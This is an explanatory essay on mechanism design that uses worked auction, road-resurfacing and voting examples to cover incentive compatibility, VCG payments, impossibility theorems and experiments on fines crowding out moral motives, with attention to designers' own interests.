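# Mechanism design when the designers have interests of their own

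## What mechanism design is and where the designer stands in it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own ends and who each know something the rule-maker does not. Auctions, voting procedures, tax schedules and the clearinghouses that match young doctors to hospitals are all mechanisms. The field is part of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists normally take the rules as given and work out how people will behave under them, whereas a mechanism designer starts with a goal and looks for rules that reach it. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls this the "engineering" side of economic theory.

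Designers need mechanisms because they lack information that other people hold and may have good reasons to misreport. A government that knew exactly which public goods its citizens wanted could pass a law providing them, and an auctioneer who knew which buyer valued a painting most could hand it to that buyer.

### Origins in the planning debate

Mechanism design grew out of a debate over socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planners could reproduce the results of free markets, and even improve on them by correcting market failures. Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied that a planned system could come close. Economists could not settle the debate at the time because, as Myerson (2007) explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, showing that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions did not prove that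 a command economy would do worse. In 1945 Hayek argued that economic institutions of every kind serve to communicate information scattered among many people. This made it possible to compare a market and a planning bureau as two systems of communication.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz followed the debate and, by Maskin's account, was frustrated that the two sides left terms such as "decentralization" undefined. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), researchers at first studied mainly how much information and computation such systems needed, and left aside whether participants would want to send honest messages. Hurwicz took up that question in a 1972 paper that introduced the idea of incentive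 compatibility. Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the theory's foundations (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, concludes that later theorems support Hayek in the original dispute if there are many buyers and sellers, none with market power, and if one person's consumption or production has no significant side effects on others. Where either condition fails, a designer can generally improve on the market.

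### The vocabulary, on one auction

Suppose a seller has a painting he has no use for, and two people, Ada and Ben, want it. Ada would pay at most $40, and Ben has a limit of his own. Each buyer's limit is private, and everyone else knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100.

Ada and Ben are the **agents**, the participants who act under the rules in pursuit of their own goals. Each agent's private figure is their **type**. More generally, a type is the private information an agent has, usually how much they value each possible outcome. The seller, who chooses the rules, is the **designer**. Maskin's examples of designers include the framers of a constitution, who design its voting procedure, and a home buyer and a builder, who design their own mechanism by negotiating a contract.

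An **outcome** here consists of who gets the painting and what each bidder pays. A **mechanism** is the set of actions open to each agent and the outcome of each combination of actions. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, distinguishes a mechanism from a game. A mechanism specifies a physical outcome (Ben has the painting and is $30 poorer), while a game also includes how much each player likes that outcome. Legislators can change the mechanism but not people's preferences, so they can change the game only by changing its rules.

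Suppose the seller wants to maximize **collective welfare**, which in the standard model is the sum of everyone's values in money. Payments cancel out of that sum because the seller receives whatever a bidder pays, so the seller only needs to get the painting to whichever bidder values it more. If the seller simply asked the two for their values and gave the painting to the higher one, both would name the largest figure they thought anyone would believe, so something has to make a high claim costly.

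The familiar answer is a first-price auction, in which both submit sealed bids and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. Ada gains nothing by bidding her full $40, even if she wins, so she will bid less. How much less depends on what she expects Ben to do. An **equilibrium** is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better on average by changing only its own. In this auction, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to offer half of what the painting is worth to them. If Ben does this, a bid of $20 wins for Ada 40% of the time and leaves her $20 ahead when it does, an average gain of $8. A bid of $15 would win less often, and a bid of $25 would win more often but at a higher price. Either would lower her average gain to $7.50. The painting goes to the bidder who values it more, although neither bid is an honest statement of value.

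### Why truth is the best bid in a second-price auction

A second-price auction changes one rule, so that the higher bidder still wins but pays the other person's bid. William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961, though stamp dealers had used it as early as 1893 (Li 2024, *Designing Simple Mechanisms*). Ada's best bid is now exactly $40. The table below shows her gain or loss from an honest bid, an overbid of $50 and an underbid of $30, against four bids that Ben might make.

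| Ben's bid | Ada bids $40 | Ada bids $50 | Ada bids $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | wins, gains $15 | wins, gains $15 | wins, gains $15 |
| $35 | wins, gains $5 | wins, gains $5 | loses, $0 |
| $45 | loses, $0 | wins, down $5 | loses, $0 |
| $60 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 |

Bidding $50 rather than $40 changes the result only when Ben bids between $40 and $50, and then Ada pays more for the painting than it is worth to her. Bidding $30 instead changes the result only when Ben bids between $30 and $40, and then she misses a purchase that would have left her better off. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She wants to win exactly when Ben bids less than $40, and bidding $40 achieves that.

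This argument holds even if Ben is dishonest or foolish. A mechanism is **strategy-proof** if truthful reporting is best for each agent whatever the others do. **Incentive compatibility** is the weaker property that truthful reporting is each agent's best choice if the others report truthfully too. Usage in the literature varies (the Academy expresses Hurwicz's original notion in the stronger form), but a mechanism can be incentive compatible without being strategy-proof, as an example below will show.

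The second-price auction also satisfies a **participation constraint**, the requirement that no agent is worse off taking part than staying out. A loser pays nothing, and an honest winner never pays more than the painting is worth to her. A compulsory entry fee of $5 would break the constraint for some types. For example, a bidder who values the painting at $20 beats an honest opponent one time in five and pays $10 on average when she wins, so she expects to gain only $2 from the auction before the fee.

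People do not always see the logic. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues gave subjects known cash values for a virtual prize and let them bid 30 times. Some played an ascending auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder is left. In theory this is equivalent to the second-price auction, since choosing when to drop out amounts to choosing a bid. The price settled at the second-highest value, as it would under honest bidding, in 76% of the ascending auctions but no more than 20% of the second-price ones. Li's explanation is that a bidder submitting a sealed bid has to reason case by case about bids she cannot see, as in the table above, whereas a bidder in the ascending auction only has to compare the current price with her own value.

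Agents who cannot follow the reasoning have to trust the designer, and designers have been wrong. The American program that assigns medical graduates to their first jobs once told applicants that ranking honestly was in their interest, but this was not true under its algorithm. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes both were honest mistakes.

### The revelation principle

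A designer looking for the best mechanism could not check them all one by one, because the possibilities are endless and include auctions with several rounds, haggling, lotteries, votes, and mixtures of these. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, makes the search much easier. It states that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise from a mechanism in which agents simply report their types and honesty is an equilibrium.

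To prove this, take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Build a new mechanism in which each agent reports a type to the designer, who works out what an agent of that type would have done in the old equilibrium, does it on the agent's behalf, and applies the old rules. If Ada could now gain by reporting $30 instead of $40, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by behaving as a bidder with a value of $30 would have. But the old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain existed. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome as before.

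When the construction is applied to the first-price auction, each bidder is asked to report their value, and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of it. If Ben reports honestly, Ada gains an average of $8 by reporting her true value of $40 and $7.50 by reporting $30 or $50, the same figures as when she chose her own bid. The rule is incentive compatible but not strategy-proof. If Ada knew that Ben had reported $10, she would report $11 and pay $5.50 instead of reporting honestly and paying $20. In the second-price auction, knowing Ben's report would not help her.

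The revelation principle lets the theorist search only the mechanisms that collect reports and satisfy a list of inequalities, which ensure that no type gains by posing as another, instead of every institution anyone might invent. But it guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose that in the second-price auction Ben always bids $100 and Ada, expecting this, always bids zero. Neither can gain by changing bids, since Ben gets the painting for nothing and Ada could win only by paying $100. Yet Ben ends up with the painting even when Ada values it more. Maskin's best-known work, from 1977, gives conditions under which a designer can write rules whose equilibria are all good.

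The proof also requires a designer the agents can trust. Myerson builds it around a "trustworthy central mediator" to whom each agent reports separately and in confidence. In the ordinary first-price auction, Ada bids $20. The seller can work out from the equilibrium that her limit is $40, but she has offered to pay only $20. In the reconstructed version, she reports $40, and only the seller's promise to charge her half keeps the price at $20. A seller who could drop that promise might demand $39, and if Ada expected this, she would not report $40. The seller must also keep Ben's report from her, or she will understate her limit. The two auctions are equivalent only if the designer has **commitment**, meaning the ability to bind itself to the announced rules.

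### What the standard model assumes about the designer

Economists working in the standard model assume that the designer can commit to the mechanism, that its objective is given, and that it has no say over **starting entitlements**, the rights and holdings agents have before the mechanism runs.

The analyst writes down a goal, such as social welfare or a seller's profit, and looks for the mechanism that best achieves it. This method also works when the designer is selfish. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) acknowledges that people with the power to choose an institution will not necessarily choose an efficient one, that their choice will probably reflect their own interests, and that the same mathematics can then predict which rules they will prefer. But in either case the analyst must supply the goal, and the mathematics cannot establish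 whose goal to use or whether a designer who professes collective welfare is really maximising something else.

Full commitment is easy to overlook because analysts assume it whenever they treat the announced rules as the rules that will apply. Hurwicz pointed out in his Nobel lecture that equilibrium arguments presuppose some machinery for producing the promised outcomes. In Myerson's example of a promise that fails, a ruler wants the owners of capital to invest it in his country, but they know that he could seize it and sell it abroad. With Myerson's numbers, an absolute ruler attracts no investment because nobody has grounds to believe him. He does better by making himself easier to overthrow. If he reforms the state so that an attempted seizure would remove him from power with a probability of about one half, he can credibly invite 52.4 units of capital.

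The participation constraint requires that each agent be no worse off taking part than staying out. Because that depends on what each agent has outside the mechanism, the constraint represents, as Myerson observes, the initial allocation of property rights. In the painting example, the seller starts with the painting and the bidders start with their money, and the analysis is the same however the seller got the painting.

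Whether an efficient result is possible can depend on who owns the object at the start. Myerson considers an owner who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. The object should change hands unless the owner values it at $80 and the buyer at $20. No incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation can guarantee this, because an owner with a value of $0 is tempted to claim $80 to get a better price. If the other person owns the object from the start, it should change hands only when its owner values it at $20 and the potential buyer at $80. A fixed price of $50, which either may refuse, achieves this. Only the initial ownership differs between the two cases, and in the standard model the designer has to take it as given.

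## How rules can make self-interest serve collective welfare, and where they cannot

When both bidders in the second-price auction bid honestly, the winner pays the other bidder's value, which is what the other bidder loses because the winner took part. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended Vickrey's idea to collective decisions in general. The resulting **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism** chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others.

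Such decisions are hardest for public goods, which everyone can enjoy once they exist. Under a scheme that economists associate with Erik Lindahl, people pay for a public good according to how much they want it. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson objected that each person would then understate their interest and leave the others to pay, which is the free rider problem. As Hurwicz recounts, Samuelson suspected that every decentralised way of providing public goods would fail for the same reason.

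### Three residents and a road

Ruth, Tom and Vera live on a private road and could resurface it for $90, split equally. The new surface is worth $70 to Ruth, $20 to Tom and $15 to Vera. That makes $105 in all, so the project would raise collective welfare by $15. After each pays $30, the net value would be $40 for Ruth, -$10 for Tom and -$15 for Vera.

A majority vote would reject the project. If the residents instead paid in proportion to their stated values, all three would gain from it, but Ruth would have a reason to lie. She would pay $60 if she answered honestly. If she claimed a value of $55, the stated values would still cover the $90 cost and she would pay only $55.

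Under VCG, the residents report their net values, and the project goes ahead if the sum is positive. Here the sum is $15. If Ruth were absent, Tom and Vera would have a total of -$25 and would leave the road alone. Her presence therefore costs them $25, which she pays on top of her $30 share, and she still comes out $15 ahead. Tom and Vera pay only their shares, because the project would go ahead without either of them (the total would be $25 without Tom and $30 without Vera). Ruth is the only *pivotal* agent, meaning one whose report changes the decision. Economists also call this version of VCG the pivotal mechanism.

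### Why honesty is the best report

The proof works for any number of agents and outcomes. Take Tom, and hold the others' reports fixed, whether or not they are honest. His payment is the best total the others could have reached without him, minus the total they report for the outcome the mechanism chooses. Subtracting that payment from his own value gives

Tom's payoff equals his true value for the outcome, plus the value the others report for it, minus the highest total they could have reached without him.

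Tom's report has no effect on the last term, so he wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two, his own true value and the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the outcome that maximises the sum of his *reported* value and the others' reported values. If he reports honestly, the two sums are the same, so no other report can do better for him.

Suppose Tom tries to stop the project by falsely claiming -60. The total falls to -35 and the road stays as it is. But without his claim the total would have been 25, so he pays $25 to avoid a loss of $10. Any claim low enough to block the project costs him the same $25.

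The last term can be any function of the other agents' reports, and the proof still holds. Each choice of function gives a different mechanism, and together these are called Groves mechanisms. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that in many settings only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and strategy-proof (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012, *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*). In this literature, "efficient" means that the chosen outcome always has the highest total value.

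### Collusion

Strategy-proofness ensures that no one gains by lying alone, but people can still gain by lying together. If Tom and Vera both claim -100, the total is -160 and the project fails. Without Tom, Ruth's 40 and Vera's -100 would still block it, so Tom is not pivotal and pays nothing, and the same is true of Vera. Together they avoid losses of $25, while Ruth misses out on the $15 she would have gained after her payment.

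The plan carries some risk. If Ruth's net value were 150, Tom and Vera's claims would still block the project, but each of them would be pivotal and pay $50. They also have to trust each other, because once Vera claims -100, Tom can go back to an honest -10 at no cost to himself, and Vera would then owe $30.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can prevent manipulation by coalitions, even if only coalitions of one particular size can form. They also showed that if values follow a normal distribution and coalitions are smaller than roughly the square root of the population, the chance that any coalition could gain more than a fixed amount per member approaches zero as the population grows. This second result offers little protection to three neighbours, or to a town in which one organised group makes up a tenth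 of the voters.

### Who receives the $25

Ruth's payment equals the combined losses of Tom and Vera, but using it to compensate them would give them a reason to exaggerate those losses. Suppose the three residents split the money equally. If Tom claims a loss of $24 instead of $10, the total of the reported values is still just positive, so the project goes ahead. Ruth's charge rises from $25 to $39, and Tom's third of it rises from $8.33 to $13.

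If none of the $25 that the residents paid for the decision goes back to them, they are $10 worse off as a group than they would have been without the project, because the new surface is worth only $15 more to them than it costs.

A designer who keeps the payments benefits when residents disagree. If each resident had a net value of 5, no one would be pivotal and the designer would receive nothing. It receives $25 because Ruth wants the project and her neighbours do not, and it would receive more if they exaggerated their opposition. The designer can also affect how much they disagree through its choice of cost shares. If it had fixed the shares in advance at $60 for Ruth, $17 for Tom and $13 for Vera, their net values would have been 10, 3 and 2, and the project would have gone ahead with no further charge. A designer who knew roughly who wanted the new surface would earn more by insisting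 on equal shares, which also sound fairer.

Theorists have long included this designer in their models. Green and Laffont describe an artificial agent, "the government or planner", who receives any surplus and whose utility is the money it receives. If the analyst counts this agent along with the residents, none of the surplus is wasted.

Some of the money can go back to the agents if no one's rebate depends on their own report. Ruggiero Cavallo, building on work by Martin Bailey, proposed giving each of *n* agents one *n*th of the smallest revenue possible given the other agents' reports. Suppose three people bid $40, $30 and $20 for a time slot that has no seller. The winner pays the second-highest bid, $30. The two higher bidders each get back a third of $20 and the lowest bidder gets a third of $30, so the group keeps $23.33 of the $30.

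This does nothing for the residents, because each of them could have made a report that left nobody pivotal. The smallest possible revenue is therefore zero, and so is the rebate. In *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) proved that when agents share a project's cost equally, no other Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit always leaves the agents at least as well off in total and sometimes better off. Guo and colleagues later found that improvements exist when the cost shares differ.

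### Why the budget cannot balance

A mechanism is **budget-balanced** if the agents' payments always add up to zero. In the mid-1970s Hurwicz, Green and Laffont, and Mark Walker each proved, in somewhat different settings, that an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism cannot also be budget-balanced. The result assumes that agents' values can vary freely and that each agent's satisfaction equals the value of the outcome minus the money paid.

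Two residents are enough to show why. By Holmström's result, Ruth's payment must consist of some amount A that depends only on Tom's report, minus Tom's reported value if the project goes ahead. Tom's payment is likewise some amount B that depends only on Ruth's report, minus Ruth's reported value if it goes ahead. For the payments to cancel, A plus B must equal the project's total net value whenever it goes ahead, and zero otherwise. Now let each resident's net value be either 10 or -4:

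| Ruth's report | Tom's report | What A + B must equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| -4 | -4 | 0 |
| 10 | -4 | 6 |
| -4 | 10 | 6 |

The top two rows contain A for both of Tom's reports and B for both of Ruth's, and they add up to 20. The bottom two rows contain the same four amounts but add up to 12, so no choice of A and B can satisfy all four rows. The payments must match a total that depends on the two reports in combination, and amounts that each depend on only one report cannot always add up to it.

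The budget does balance if the mechanism ignores one agent's report and gives that agent the payments from the others. Suppose it ignores Vera's report, applies VCG to Ruth and Tom, and gives Vera whatever they pay. Vera cannot affect the money she receives, so she has no reason to lie. Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, call such an agent a "sink". They proved that with three or more alternatives, every strategy-proof, budget-balanced mechanism that uses no lottery and treats the alternatives alike must have one. Such a mechanism sometimes makes the wrong decision. With Ruth as the sink, only Tom and Vera's -25 would count, and the mechanism would reject the project. In the best mechanism of this kind, the worst-case loss per agent is inversely proportional to the number of agents, so ignoring one person matters much less in a city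 than on a road with three houses.

Designers can also settle for something weaker than strategy-proofness. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a mechanism that is efficient, budget-balanced and incentive compatible, provided that everyone knows how likely each type is. Groves and John Ledyard dropped the request for honest reports. In the simplest version of their mechanism, as Hurwicz describes it, each participant names a number within set limits. With three or more participants, it has equilibria in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but a participant's best number depends on what the others choose. Hurwicz thought that if mechanisms like this one count as decentralised, Samuelson's general pessimism about public goods was mistaken.

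### When people can refuse

Tom and Vera end up worse off under VCG than if the road had stayed as it was. They cannot avoid this by staying away, because the project would go ahead without them and they would still owe their shares. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) asked what remains possible if nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo. They considered strategy-proof mechanisms that choose between the status quo and one alternative and that no other such mechanism improves on. Of these, only unanimity treats all agents alike, and it would let either Tom or Vera veto the project alone.

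Voluntary participation can prevent efficient trade even between two people. Suppose Ada owns a painting and Ben wants to buy it. Each privately values it at an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Efficiency requires a sale whenever Ben values the painting more than Ada does. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no mechanism can guarantee this if it is incentive compatible, satisfies the participation constraint and receives no outside subsidy.

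Keeping both Ada and Ben honest takes more money than their trade creates. If Ada's value is $40, she could pose as an owner with a value of $41. She would do as well as that owner, and a dollar better whenever she sold, because the painting is worth a dollar less to her. The mechanism must therefore leave her better off than the $41 owner by a dollar times the chance of a sale. The $41 owner needs a similar advantage over the $42 owner, and so on up to $100, where the participation constraint sets the minimum gain at zero. If the painting changes hands whenever Ben values it more than Ada does, these advantages add up to about $18 for an owner with a value of $40, and to $16.67 on average over all of Ada's possible values. Ben must expect another $16.67 for the same reason. Together they need $33.33 on average, but efficient trade creates only $16.67, so an outsider would have to supply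 the rest.

No mechanism can make trade fully efficient on these terms, so some worthwhile sales must fail. A designer who knew both values could achieve an expected gain of about $16.67. Without that knowledge, the best mechanism achieves about $14.06, or 84% as much, by allowing a sale only when Ben's value exceeds Ada's by at least $25. A simple bargaining game gives this result. Ada and Ben each name a price, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, Ada asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and Ben offers two thirds of his plus $8.33. If the painting is worth $50 to her and $70 to him, she asks for $58.33 and he offers $55, so they don't trade and they lose a gain of $20.

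This mechanism works as planned only if Ada and Ben have correct beliefs about each other. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, compared it with a fixed price of $50 that either person may refuse. The fixed price is strategy-proof and achieves expected gains of 1/8, or 75% of the full-information figure. They also proved that if both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average secures at least half the possible gains, so the designer needs to know only the average to guarantee that share. A broker who controlled the trade and wanted to profit from it would block far more sales, in this example allowing only those where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50.

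Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes one buyer and one seller, whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges. In Myerson's example in the previous section, each person had only two possible values, so the theorem did not rule out a fully efficient fixed price. According to earlier results reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The theorem therefore matters most in negotiations between few parties. Figueroa (2026) starts from it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* to analyse deals over several assets at once, such as patent portfolios.

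### Decisions without money

All the mechanisms so far, apart from simple votes, rely on payments, which are not allowed in elections and many other public decisions. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently showed how much this limits the choice of rules. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, each can win under some set of ballots, and voters may rank them in any order. Then the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

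The problem is familiar from ordinary elections. Suppose nine residents vote on what to do with a vacant plot. Four want a garden, four want a playground and one wants a car park, and the garden wins ties. If the car park's supporter prefers the playground to the garden, she should vote for the playground.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) gives a short proof that the problem is general. Suppose the garden wins, and one voter then changes her ballot but keeps the garden above everything it was above before. Under a strategy-proof rule the garden must still win, because otherwise a voter with the new ranking would do better to submit the old one. So an alternative everyone ranks first must win.

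Reny starts with ballots on which everyone puts the garden first and the playground last, then raises the playground to the top of one ballot after another. The garden wins at the start and the playground at the end, so one voter's ballot, say Nora's, must switch the result. Reny then rearranges the ballots until everyone except Nora ranks the garden last. After these changes, only the playground could replace the garden as winner. But the ballots can all rank the car park above the playground, and then the playground cannot win, because it would have to keep winning even after everyone moved the car park to first place. So the garden wins although everyone but Nora ranks it last, and it must therefore win whenever she ranks it first. The same argument produces a dictator for each alternative, and these must all be the same person, since two dictators with different favourites could not both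 get their way.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs a third alternative, and majority voting between only two is strategy-proof. The theorem does not apply to VCG because money restricts what agents can want. Nobody prefers the same road at a higher price, so some rankings never occur. Drawing a voter by lot and letting them decide is also strategy-proof, but almost everyone else may dislike the outcome.

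### What "welfare" means here

Nath and Sandholm follow standard usage in defining social welfare as the sum of the agents' valuations. In this model, a valuation is the amount of money an agent would give up to have the outcome. Choosing this definition settles several ethical questions.

It counts a dollar equally whoever would pay it, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's urgent need. It ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Vera's $15 loss counts against the road project, but it would count no more if she were already the worst-off person on the street. It also ignores the reasons behind a value, so if Tom opposed the project only to spite Ruth, his -10 would count in full. It leaves out people outside the mechanism, such as visitors who use the road or whoever buys Tom's house next year.

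Analysts also have to decide whether to count the designer's revenue as part of total welfare. Guo and colleagues leave it out and measure what the agents have left after paying, because nobody profits from the payments in the cases they study. The road project leaves the residents $10 worse off, so it lowers welfare by that measure. If the designer's $25 counts, it raises welfare by $15.

Strategy-proofness does not require any of these choices. Nath and Sandholm describe a wider class of rules, called affine maximisers, which multiply each agent's value by a weight and may add a fixed bonus to some outcomes. These rules are also strategy-proof with suitable payments. If Tom's and Vera's values count double, the weighted total for the road is 40 - 20 - 30 = -10, and the project fails. Tom then pays $5 and Vera $10 for having changed the decision, and neither could do better by lying. A designer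 who disliked roadworks could add a bonus of 20 to leaving the road alone, and residents still couldn't gain by lying, so honest reports don't show that a mechanism serves the people who make them.

### Choosing what to give up

The table shows how the residents would fare, compared with no project, under some of the rules described above. All of these rules are strategy-proof.

| Rule | Project | Ruth | Tom | Vera | Left over |
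|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | goes ahead | +$15 | -$10 | -$15 | $25 |
| VCG with Vera as the sink | goes ahead | +$30 | -$10 | -$5 | $0 |
| VCG with Ruth as the sink | fails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| VCG with Tom and Vera counting double | fails | $0 | -$5 | -$10 | $15 |
| Majority vote or unanimity | fails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Plain VCG always finds the outcome with the highest total value, but the residents cannot get back the surplus it collects. A sink keeps the money among the residents but gives one of them no say in the decision. Voting is simple and costs nothing to run, but it ignores how much more the new surface is worth to Ruth than to her neighbours. The impossibility theorems rule out a mechanism that avoids all these defects, but they do not determine which defect to accept.

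Ruth does best when Vera is the sink, while Tom and Vera would rather the project failed at no cost to them. A designer who keeps the surplus does best under plain VCG. The residents could vote on which rule to use, but with three or more rules on the ballot, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also applies to that vote. Someone has to choose the rule before anyone reports a value, and nothing in the mathematics prevents that person from having a stake in the result.

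## The assumption that people are self-interested

Everyone in the examples so far has tried to get the best result for themselves. Real people are often less selfish, but how much this matters to mechanism design depends on which of three claims the designer relies on. The first is that people are selfish. The second, a maxim of the philosopher David Hume, is that rules should be safe even if people are selfish. The third is that rules do not change how selfish people are. Economists call the third claim **separability** because it treats the effects of incentives and of moral motives as separate.

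The theory assumes less selfishness than it seems to. In VCG, an agent can value an outcome for any reason, including concern for other people. But the proof that honesty is best assumes that Tom does not care what other people pay. If he wanted to save Ruth money, he could misreport his $10 loss as zero, which would cut her payment from $25 to $15 and cost him nothing.

### Hume's maxim

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is "a knave" who acts only from private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. Hume was thinking mainly of rulers. Without a government designed this way, he wrote, people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed Hume's phrase about knaves.

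Yet he also thought the supposition "false in fact", and it is false of some designers too. In laboratory auctions, some sellers cheat less than they could without being detected. He gave two reasons for designing as if the supposition were true, and neither depends on most people being selfish in their private lives. The first is that people behave worse in groups than alone, because their own party will approve of whatever helps the party. The second is that an assembly decides by majority, so if 51 of 100 senators follow their private interest, the senate acts as if all 100 did.

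The maxim does need separability. Suppose 80 of 100 villagers clear a shared ditch each spring out of duty, and the other 20 stay at home. The village introduces a fine large enough to bring out those 20. If the fine leaves the sense of duty alone, all 100 turn up, and the only drawback of guarding against knaves is the trouble of collecting fines. But suppose 30 of the dutiful villagers would lose more by giving up the day than by paying the fine, and they now feel that paying it fulfils their duty. Then only 70 turn up, so this village was better off without the fine, even though it would still be useful in a village made up entirely of knaves.

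*Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) says that Hume and the other classical writers took moral motives seriously but assumed that incentives would not weaken them. Hume's account of the British constitution depends on this assumption. He argued that the House of Commons, which controlled the Crown's money, had not taken all the Crown's power because the Crown had offices to give away, and the members who wanted them formed a majority with the "honest and disinterested part of the house". The arrangement works only if the honest members stay honest while the Crown rewards their colleagues.

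### Fines at the day-care centre

The best-known test of introducing an incentive where people had relied on goodwill took place in Haifa in 1998. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and their contracts specified no consequence for lateness. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The owner kept the fines, and the teacher who stayed behind got nothing extra. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

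These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. In one, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, but after the fine they saw it as a service they could buy. If so, separability fails, because the fine removed a moral motive.

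The other explanation does not assume that parents have moral motives. Before the fine, parents did not know how an owner would respond to repeated lateness, and she might have excluded their child. By setting a fine of 10 shekels, the owner showed that she was lenient. Selfish parents would then come late more often, and would continue after the fine ended because they still knew she was lenient. The continued lateness is harder to explain by a change in norms, unless parents also believe that anything once sold stays for sale, even at a price of zero.

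*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), by the same economists, recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose at the six centres that introduced a fine, most of all among families who had often been late before. This time, it rose significantly further after the fine ended. These results make a fluke less likely, but the study is not an independent replication.

When a French city later introduced fines at its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell instead. The city had consulted parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The threat of exclusion would deter selfish parents, while the consultation and the appeal on behalf of staff might preserve moral motives. Because the city combined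 these measures, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered.

### What an incentive reveals about the person who set it

The researchers in Haifa decided where the fine would apply, but in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), one participant chose whether to threaten another with a fine, so the choice could reveal the first participant's motives.

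The subjects were 238 students in Bonn, who played in anonymous pairs and met only once. An "investor" and a "trustee" each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenter tripled it. The investor also named the sum they wanted back, and the trustee chose how much of the tripled amount to return. In only one of the game's two versions, the investor could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units for returning less than the requested sum. The investor did not receive the fine. A selfish trustee would return nothing without a threat and at most 4 units with one.

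| Average result | Investor could not fine | Investor threatened a fine | Investor chose not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by investor | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Returned by trustee | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Returned, as share of tripled amount | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final money | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who waived the fine also sent more, which accounts for part of the difference in returns. After allowing for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that threatening the fine reduced returns by about 4.6 units.

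The effect of threatening a fine depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two thirds of the tripled amount would leave the investor and the trustee with equal sums. When investors asked for no more than that, those who threatened a fine got back 35% and those who waived it got back 43%, a difference that could be chance. When investors asked for more than an equal share, those who threatened a fine got back 22% and those who waived it got back 60%. Only 15 investors waived the fine in this experiment, so these comparisons rest on few pairs, but they suggest that trustees were punishing greed more than resisting control.

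Two thirds of the investors threatened the fine, although they earned less by doing so. To find out whether they had misjudged the trustees, the experimenters showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved with and without the threat, and 34 of them still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that the investors wanted to punish cheats. An investor in this experiment is a designer on a very small scale, and most of them chose a rule that satisfied a motive of their own but reduced their income.

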